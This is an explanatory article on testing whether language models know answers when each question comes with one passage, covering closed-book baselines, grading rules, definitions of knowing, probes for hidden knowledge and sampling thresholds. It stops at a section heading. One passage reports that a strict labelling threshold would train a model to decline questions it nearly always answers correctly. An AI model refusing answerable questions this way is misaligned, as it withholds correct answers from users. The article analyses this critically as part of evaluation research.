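# Testing whether a language model knows an answer with one passage per question

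## Question answering with one passage, and where an answer can come from

Question answering is a long-standing task in computing: a person puts a question in ordinary language and a program returns an answer. A large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, can find an answer in two places. Training leaves many facts stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A user or developer can also hand the model a text along with the question. Commercial systems often retrieve several such texts at once, and it then becomes hard to say which source an answer came from. Researchers therefore use a simpler arrangement, single-context question answering, in which each question comes with exactly one passage. ("Context" is the usual word for the passage in research papers.)

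### One question, asked three times

Suppose an evaluator has the question "In what year did the keepers first light the lamp at Harrow Point?", where both the question and the place are invented and the correct answer is 1871. The evaluator first asks the question closed-book, meaning without a passage. The model may reply "1871", reply "1868", or say that it does not know.

The evaluator then asks again and supplies a passage that contains the answer: "The keepers at Harrow Point first lit the lamp in the autumn of 1871, two years after the masons finished the tower." The last time, the passage is about a different lighthouse: "At Carrick Ness, the next light up the coast, the keepers first lit the lamp in 1883." This passage also gives the year a lighthouse was first lit, but it doesn't answer the question. A model that replies "1883" has mistaken the year in the passage for the answer.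 A model that gave 1871 closed-book should give it again here, and one that didn't know the answer should say so.

A model's parametric knowledge is the information that training has stored in its weights, which are its parameters. Its contextual knowledge is whatever it can take from the passage it is given. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counts either source as relevant if it holds information from which the model can produce the correct answer, and calls a question unanswerable when neither source does. The proper response is then an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Whether a question is answerable therefore depends on both the passage and the model. With the Carrick Ness passage, the Harrow Point question is answerable for a model that has 1871 stored in its weights and unanswerable for one that does not.

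Other papers use "unanswerable" differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) collects 1,032 questions, from sites such as Quora, that three analysts working separately all judged to have no answer. No model can answer those questions, however much text it was trained on. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, distinguish such questions from those that merely come with the wrong passage, which a model can still answer if it has the fact in its weights. They therefore say evaluators should separate the questions each model can answer without a passage from those it cannot. They also point out that this is possible only for questions that make sense without a passage, such as "Who is the current president?" A closed-book test of "What did the narrator mean?" measures nothing, because the question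 makes sense only with its passage.

The answers in these tests are short-form, meaning a few words, such as a year, a name or a place. A long-form answer runs to several sentences or paragraphs and makes many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong, so a single grade of "correct" doesn't fit it.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when each comes with a helpful passage. It may have been able to answer 75 of them without the passages, or only five. The score is the same in both cases, but the two models would behave very differently on a subject absent from their training data.

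Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, created this ambiguity on purpose. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT already answered correctly, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and supplied a one-sentence passage stating the answer to each. Every model they tried scored at or near 100%, but it was unclear whether the models had used the passage or their memory. When the researchers replaced the real names with made-up ones, so that "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights, scores stayed nearly perfect. The models could therefore answer these questions by reading alone, though they may still have answered from memory when the names were real. When the passage contradicted what the models remembered, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 under one of its two prompts, scored below 70 out of 100 because they often gave the remembered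 answer or wrongly abstained. These models are old and the sentences are very easy, but the ambiguity does not depend on either.

Reporting a closed-book score as well partly solves this problem. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark built on long documents, gives an average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The difference means that models answered at least 42 in 100 questions correctly only when they had the document. But they may have answered up to 31 in 100 correctly both ways, and for those the two scores don't show whether the answer came from the document or from what the model already knew. For example, models answered a question about the 2030 date for malaria targets without the document. The date is a well-known public fact, but a model given the document could also have found it there.

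A model that answers correctly closed-book may also have guessed rather than remembered. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models answered questions about a collection of documents without seeing any of them. They got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2%. The researchers attribute about 3 points of that average to chance on yes/no and other two-option questions, and about 8 points to facts recalled from training. Because they split the average by question type, a lucky guess on an open question would presumably count as recall, so the 8 points are better read as an upper estimate.

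A model can also use related knowledge to guess an answer. *OKBench* (2025) asks four-option questions about recent news, and even small models score above the 25% expected from random choice. Many of the stories had been running for months, and a model that has read about an election campaign can make a reasonable guess about the latest development. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on Bangladesh's changing customs rules. Without documents, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 69.57% of its four-option questions and 41.81% of the questions that asked for a value set by one named rule. The options probably explain some of this gap, but not all of it, because the two sets differ in more than format.

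An evaluator needs to make the comparison question by question. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, a study of reading. They discarded every question that a model answered correctly with no passage and measured accuracy on the rest. This filter works well when lucky guesses are rare, but badly on yes/no questions, because a model that knows nothing gets about half of them right and the filter keeps only those it guessed wrong.

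Their main result suggests that the two sources are hard to separate completely. The passages came from Wikipedia, in versions rewritten by later editors. On yes/no questions, one small model scored 71.1% when the passage closely resembled the text in its training data and 12.5% when the resemblance was weakest. The filter may help to explain why the lower score is below 50%, but not why accuracy fell as the wording became less like the training text. People who answered from the same rewritten passages showed no such steady decline. Familiarity with a text seems to be able to help a model read a passage even when the model cannot produce the answer without it.

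### Earlier reading tests, 2016 to 2022

The tests in this part are old. Current models have long surpassed the systems originally evaluated on them, though researchers still use the questions and scoring rules.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it and highlighted the answers in its text. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, objected that because every question had an answer in its paragraph, a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it.

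SQuAD 2.0 addressed this by adding 53,775 questions that their paragraphs did not answer. The workers who wrote them had to stay on the paragraph's subject and make sure the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the treaty, so the Act is the tempting wrong answer. A system earned full credit on such a question only by abstaining. The best system scored 85.8 on the old questions but 66.3 on the old and new questions combined. On the combined set, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to the new questions were the tempting ones the workers had made sure were there. "Unanswerable" here means unanswerable from the paragraph, which was a reasonable shorthand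 in 2018 because the systems tested had little general knowledge to use instead.

A year later, in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 existing datasets into one format of question, passage and answer to test whether systems trained on some kinds of text could handle others. The answer had to appear word for word in the passage. Fisch and colleagues left out unanswerable questions because their attempts to generate them automatically produced too many faulty ones. The collection matters here mainly because Kim and colleagues used three of its datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They cut the passages to 100-word extracts containing the answer and made their own unanswerable cases by other means.

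Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to ask whether reading tests required reading. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained systems on data in which they had scrambled either the passage or the question. A system that sees only the question, or the question with an unusable passage, is called a question-only baseline. On a test made from children's books, where the task is to fill in a missing word, one such system got 55.7% of the missing verbs right, compared with 52.5% for the same design with the real passages. SQuAD depended much more on the passage, with scores of 4.0 without usable passages and 79.1 with them. A language model today might score higher on SQuAD without the passage because it can write down an answer it remembers, whereas the 2018 system had no large store of facts and had to select a phrase from the text it was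 given.

In multiple-choice tests, the question and options can also give clues to the answer. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a model on questions and options alone, and it reached 57%, 69% and 52% on three datasets with four options per question. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and a reader can rule out "David" without seeing the passage. To measure how far the options can be narrowed down this way, Liusie and colleagues calculated an effective number of options, 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy of the probabilities *p* that the model gives to the options. Four equally likely options give *H* = 2 and an effective number of 4. If David is ruled out and the other three are equally likely, the number is 3. Graduate students who saw no passages got 92% right on the 100 questions where the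 number was lowest, and 32% where it was highest, so the clues are in the questions themselves and people can use them too.

### Grading a short answer

All these figures depend on someone, or something, deciding which answers are correct. The older method is string matching, which compares the characters or words of the reply with a list of reference answers. Exact match gives credit only if the reply equals a reference once the program has dropped punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision *P*, the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply:

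F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference is "1871" and the model replies "The lamp was first lit in 1871", the reply is correct but exact match gives it 0. Only one of its six words, not counting the article, matches the reference, so *P* = 1/6, *R* = 1 and F1 is about 0.29. A looser rule, containment, accepts any reply that contains the reference. It would accept this reply, but also the wrong answer "1883, not 1871".

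String matching rejected correct answers even before chatbots. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's SQuAD answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly, mostly because people marked different spans for the same answer, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The problem grew worse with models that write full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues found that more than half of the failures of string matching were answers with the same meaning as the reference. String matching can also misrank systems. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the system that human graders placed first on Natural Questions, at 80.3%, came second under string matching, at 61.8%.

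Many researchers now give the question, the reference and the reply to another language model and ask it for a verdict. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, on 1,288 answers, the correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model judge. That judge did well on numbers and less well on answers such as job titles. For list answers, *ListQA* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

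A model judge still relies on the list of reference answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check the facts behind a sample of answers from five systems, then measured how far each grader was too lenient or too strict. Their own grader, FactForm, also uses evidence it retrieves from Wikipedia.

| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
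|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| F1 score | 67% | 7% |
| Containment | 28% | 6% |
| Model judge with reference list, yes/no verdict | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

Except for FactForm, these graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. The model judge does so largely when the reference list is incomplete or out of date. In a one-passage test, if the grader rejects a correct closed-book answer, the evaluator wrongly records that the model did not know the answer.

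Abstentions need a separate rule. Kim and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it contains a phrase from their list.

Even a perfect grader judges only one reply at a time. One correct closed-book reply may be luck, so researchers ask the same question many times, and they must still decide how many correct replies count as knowing the answer. It is harder to show that a model doesn't know an answer. A model that fails on the Harrow Point question may not know the date, or may know it but fail to produce it under that wording, and a passage that looks useless may still prompt the right answer. An evaluator who can establish both when a model knows an answer and when it doesn't can combine this with whether the passage supplies the answer, and can say for each of the four combinations whether the model should have answered. The results may still not hold for a system that reads ten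 passages and writes a page, which is closer to what most systems in use do than answering from a single passage.

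## What it means for a model to know an answer

An evaluator needs a definition of knowing before marking the Harrow Point question as known for a model. Researchers use several definitions, and a model can know a fact under one but not another. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know, notes that the field has not agreed on a practical definition.

### From one correct answer to many

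On the least demanding definition, a model knows a fact if it gives the correct answer once. This definition goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), whose LAMA test turned facts into sentences with a missing word and measured how highly a model ranked the right word. But the result can depend on the wording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but choose "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". For this reason, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound on what a model knows.

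A stricter definition requires reliably correct answers to one wording. The evaluator asks the same question several times and works out how often the model is right. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, grade a question *q* as

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct replies and *i* the number of incorrect ones. They ask eight times and require a grade above 0.5, though other thresholds are possible. The formula leaves out replies that are only partly correct and replies that don't attempt an answer. A model that answers "1871" once and declines seven times therefore gets a grade of 1, the same as a model that answers "1871" every time. Such replies made up less than 5% of the total in their study, but an evaluator who cares about abstention has to count them separately.

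*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fully knowing a fact if it ranks every correct answer, including variants such as "NYC" and "New York City", above every plausible wrong one.

The most demanding definition requires a model to answer correctly across different wordings and in both directions of the relation. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" ask about the same fact in opposite directions. Calderon and colleagues call a question "direct" if it follows the order of the source text and "reverse" if it goes the other way. They write two wordings of each, and they count a model as knowing the fact only if its grade on each of the four questions is above 0.5.

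A model that passes all four questions also answers each of them reliably, and a model that answers a question reliably has answered it correctly at least once. The ranking definition does not fit this order. It is strict, because a model fails if it ranks even one wrong answer too high, but a model can pass without ever giving the correct answer.

### The ranking score and hidden knowledge

Let *A* be the set of correct answers to a question *q*, *B* the set of plausible wrong ones, and *S*(*q*, *a*) a score, computed from the model, for how likely *a* is to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues compare every correct answer with every wrong one:

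*K*(*q*) = (number of pairs *a* in *A*, *b* in *B* with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

Here |*A*| and |*B*| are the sizes of the two sets. The score *K* for the fact is the average of *K*(*q*) over all wordings of the question. Full knowledge means *K* = 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

The result depends on where *S* comes from. An external score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. An internal score uses the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from these states whether an answer is correct. If *K* is higher with an internal score than with any external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

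Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", which they put to the model Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
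| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model is more likely to produce "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" is no more likely than any of them, so *K* is 3/8 by this measure. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so it can be perfect even when the probe gives every answer a low probability of being correct.

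The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher average *K* than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

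Some of this could be luck, since a random ranking of ten different wrong answers and the correct one would put the correct one first one time in eleven. The researchers also tested only one wording of each question, although their definition covers every wording. Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because many of the correct answers were never sampled.

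Knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may also show in its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking them by the gap between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" got this order right 89% of the time. The scores favoured "YES" so strongly that differences in the gap never changed the answer, but moving the cut-off between the two words raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

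Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. But they tested artificial logic and maze problems, and their explanation doesn't carry over directly to *K*, because Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with output probabilities, and moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers to a question. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe, or better. Answers that are short names leave less room for such clues, but only a comparison with a classifier given only the text can rule them out.

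A probe may also just detect easy questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's hidden states did about as well in most cases, since models tend to get the same questions right. A model's own states had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where the two models' results differed. This is a problem for claims that a model knows when it will be right, but less so for *K*, which compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot help distinguish them.

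### Storing a fact and recalling it

Calderon and colleagues look for stored but unexpressed facts without opening up the model. They distinguish encoding a fact, meaning that training has stored it, from knowing it. To test encoding, they recreate the setting in which the model probably met the fact. For example, they supply the start of the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money and stop just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about the bassist that follows the same text. Writing *E* for these two tasks and *Q* for the four questions asked without the article, the definitions are:

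- a model encodes the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*;
- a model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a thinking model might work out a fact it had not stored. Each fact falls into one of five groups, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the models.

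| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 0.9 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 0.5 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 13.0 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Not encoded, not known | 85.2 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them, according to the paper's summary. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded. Facts from little-read articles were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from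 the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each encoding task and each knowledge question. It would pass at least one of two encoding tasks for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real failures are not independent, since a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the next, so the true effect is smaller. Using only the direct questions gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5 passed both wordings for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it could not reliably recall about one encoded fact in six when asked in the original direction.

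The start of an article may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from the preceding text, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Accounts of knowledge from philosophy

Fierro and colleagues took five philosophical accounts of knowledge and turned each into a condition that a language model could meet. In the table, *p* is a statement such as "Platypuses are mammals".

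| Account | Philosopher cited | A model knows *p* if |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Sartwell | *p* is true, the model is confident of *p* and of everything that follows from it, and it believes nothing that contradicts *p* |
| Justified true belief | Nozick | *p* is true, the model is confident of it, and there is at least a partial explanation of why |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | Williamson | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
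| Intellectual virtue | Zagzebski | *p* is true, the model believes it, and only the aim of truth led it to that belief |
| Successful prediction | Austin | the model probably has true belief, in Sartwell's sense, of *p* and of relevant statements that follow from it |

In a test of these accounts, Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. On Sartwell's account, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this on Nozick's account, because it could give correct reasons, and on Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Sartwell's condition is strict, and many people who have never thought about whether platypuses lay eggs would also fail it.

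The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Most in both groups agreed with the virtue account (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). The account is very difficult to test, because nobody has an established way to show that a model reached an answer by aiming at the truth. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no.

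Most tests of language models check only that the model gives a true answer. That is a weaker requirement than any of these accounts, except an extreme reading of Williamson's in which the model knows whatever it asserts. Reverse questions bring a test closer to Austin's account because they check whether the model can use a fact to answer a related question.

### Four hard cases

None of the philosophers who discuss guessing would count a lucky guess as knowledge. Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, and Nozick holds that it has no justification. But a test that requires only one correct answer does count a lucky guess as knowledge. Repeating the question rules out guesses that change between attempts, but a model can also make the same guess every time. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid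 Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish.

To show how common this is, they asked models about invented people, for whom there was no fact to remember. In thousands of cases, a model still ranked the same answer among its top three for at least five wordings. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, and found that the model had probably used such a shortcut for 510 of them. Consistency across wordings is therefore weak evidence of recall. The ranking definition has the same weakness, since a rule about Swedish-sounding names would put Sweden above every other country. A reverse question is a better check, because the rule does not help a model name the author from a description of her.

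**A model may recall a fact in only one direction.** In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions when given the description, but the right description for only 0.1% when given the name. With real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. These are older models, but Calderon and colleagues still found the effect in GPT-5. Without thinking, it passed the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. Thinking reduced this difference from 9 points to 2.

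In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question contains the answer, so a model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can recall who his mother is and check whether she is the person named in the question, using only the direction it already knows.

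Ranking answers with a probe, or by the probability of "True", has the same problem, because the model reads each candidate before scoring it. Ranking them by the probability that the model produces them avoids this. In the tests that Berglund and colleagues ran on invented people, a model that had to work backwards was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, so *K* would be close to 0.5. Under the definition based on one wording, whether the model counts as knowing such a fact depends on which direction the evaluator chose. Only the definition with all four questions reliably excludes it.

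A model can infer a right answer from other facts. For example, it may not have stored where Oasis played their first gig, but may know that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. If it reasons its way to "the Boardwalk", all the definitions based on answers can count the fact as known. The encoding test distinguishes such cases, which are rare in WikiProfile. At most 3.2% of facts for any model were known with thinking but not encoded, and some of those may be stored facts that the encoding tasks missed. The difference matters little for deciding whether a model should have answered, as long as the inference is reliable, but it matters more for finding out what training stored.

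**An answer recalled only after reasoning.** Reasoning helps models recall facts even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, mostly on simple questions that needed a single fact. With up to 100 attempts at each question, the models found a correct answer to more questions when reasoning was on, in some cases nearly twice as many.

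Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. The content of the reasoning matters too. Models often wrote down related facts before answering, and giving them a short list of those facts with reasoning off restored most of the gain. When a model made up some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

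A model may recall some facts only with reasoning on, so whether it counts as knowing them depends on the settings. If an evaluator asks a question without the passage and with reasoning off, then asks it again with the passage and with reasoning on, they may attribute an answer to the passage when the model recalled it by reasoning. Apart from the passage, the settings should be the same both times.

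### What "absent" can mean

Failing a strict definition of knowing is weaker evidence that a model lacks a fact than failing a loose one. For example, a model that fails one of the four WikiProfile questions may still answer the other three every time. The evidence that the fact is missing is much stronger if the model gets no question right, in any wording, with or without thinking, and also cannot complete the original article.

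| Test the model fails | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| One answer to one question | The model did not produce the answer on this attempt |
| Reliable answers to one wording | The model cannot be counted on for the answer with this wording and these settings |
| Ranking correct answers above wrong ones | This score does not fully separate right from wrong answers, though another score might |
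| All wordings and both directions | At least one form of the question defeats the model |
| Every encoding task | Training probably did not store the fact, unless some untried prompt would bring it out |

An evaluator should label a fact "known" only if the model passes a strict test, since it can pass a lenient one with a lucky guess. For "unknown", the model should fail even a lenient test, because otherwise the label may include facts that it recalls some of the time. Facts for which the model passes only the lenient test are better left out or reported separately.

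Some researchers define "absent" knowledge differently. *KScope* (2025) examines how a model's answers are distributed over a fixed set of options, and calls knowledge absent only if the model favors none of them. Under this scheme, a model that always dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1868 has consistent wrong knowledge. The tests above would record only that it does not know the date. They would not distinguish its firm false belief from having no belief, although a model with no belief is much more likely to abstain.

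In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a fact was absent from the training data. They wrote multiple-choice questions from the public training text of OLMo 2, a family of models. The largest model got 80–83% of these right, so having seen a fact did not guarantee a correct answer. For comparison, they collected questions about events after the models' release and removed any that one of three models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without seeing the options. The largest model still picked the right option for about 44% of the remaining questions, probably because the options made it easier to guess, as with the news questions in *OKBench*.

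For the one-passage test, a model counts as knowing an answer if it can produce it in the setting where the evaluator will ask for it. If a probe can find the lighting date in a model's hidden states but the model never gives it in 1,000 attempts, "I don't know" is still the best reply that model can make.

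## Testing for knowledge by asking repeatedly without a passage

To find out whether a model can reliably produce an answer, researchers ask it the same closed-book question several times and count the correct replies. Kim and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. Ask the question with no passage and sample ten replies. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 1.0. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes its top choice, so ten replies would normally be ten copies of one.
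2. Compare each reply with the reference answer and mark it correct or incorrect.
3. Divide the number of correct replies *m* by the number of replies *n*. The result, *r* = *m*/*n*, is the consistency rate.
4. Label the question known if *r* is above 0.7, which with ten replies means at least eight correct, and unknown if *r* is 0.
5. Leave out every question in between, then draw equal numbers of known and unknown questions at random.

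A model that dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1871 in nine replies out of ten has a consistency rate of 0.9, so the question counts as known for that model. If it gives 1871 in only three of the ten, the question is excluded from the test.

Other researchers choose different cut-offs. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) also samples ten replies, but counts a question as known only if all ten are correct. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) sampled eight replies to each of 1.58 million questions about Arab culture and added a "weak" label for questions between known and unknown. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a scheme called SliCK, which puts each question into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's top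 choice and 16 sampled replies, giving 170 replies per question.

| Study | Replies | Known | In between | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | 8–10 correct | 1–7 correct, left out | 0 correct |
| *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* | 10 | 10 correct | – | 0–9 correct |
| Aijaz and colleagues | 8 | 6–8 correct | 2–5 correct, "weak" | 0–1 correct |
| Gekhman and colleagues (SliCK) | 170 | 1 or more correct, in three grades | – | 0 correct |

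A question that a model answers correctly nine times in ten therefore counts as known under the first rule but unknown under the second. In SliCK, one correct reply in 170 is enough to give a question the lowest grade of "known".

### What ten replies can show

Sampled replies to an identical prompt are independent of one another. If the model has a chance *p* of being right on each try, the probability of exactly *m* correct replies out of ten is

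C(10, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵐ

where C(10, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* replies from ten. For a question that the model gets right one time in ten, all ten replies are wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. About a third of such questions end up with the label "unknown".

If a model fails all ten attempts at a question, the 95% upper bound on its success rate *p* is 26%, found by solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05. A model with a higher success rate would get at least one of the ten replies right more than 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

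The bound is a worst case, and the share of wrong labels depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has no chance of answering 600 questions correctly and a 10% chance per attempt on each of another 100. About 35 of those 100 will also be labeled "unknown", so roughly one in 18 "unknown" labels will be for questions the model can sometimes answer.

The next table gives the probability of each result for a range of true success rates.

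| Chance of success per try | None correct | 1–7 correct | 8 or more | 7 or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 65% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 30% | 3% | 97% | 0.2% | 1% | ≈ 0 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 94% | 5% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 70% | ≈ 0 | 62% | 38% | 65% | 3% |
| 80% | ≈ 0 | 32% | 68% | 88% | 11% |
| 90% | ≈ 0 | 7% | 93% | 99% | 35% |

A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly gets at least eight of ten replies right only 38% of the time, but at least seven right 65% of the time. If Kim and colleagues had written "at least 0.7" instead of "above 0.7", about a quarter of such questions would have moved from the discarded group to the known one. Requiring all ten has a much larger effect, since even a model with a 90% chance passes only 35% of the time. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* uses its labels to train models to decline unknown questions, so this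 requirement would teach a model to decline many questions that it nearly always gets right. A high threshold, which the paper describes as the conservative choice, reduces wrong answers but also loses many right ones.

More replies help with most questions, but not with those close to a cut-off. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), which estimates success rates in the same way in order to choose examples for prompts, shows this with Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate is a distance *d* from the cut-off, the rate measured after *n* replies falls on the wrong side with a probability of at most e^(−2*nd*²). For *d* = 0.2, this bound drops from 45% with ten replies to 0.03% with 100. For *d* = 0.02, it is still 92% with 100 replies. If the true rate is exactly on the cut-off, the measured rate will fall on each side about half the time, however often the evaluator asks.

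### Leaving out the middle

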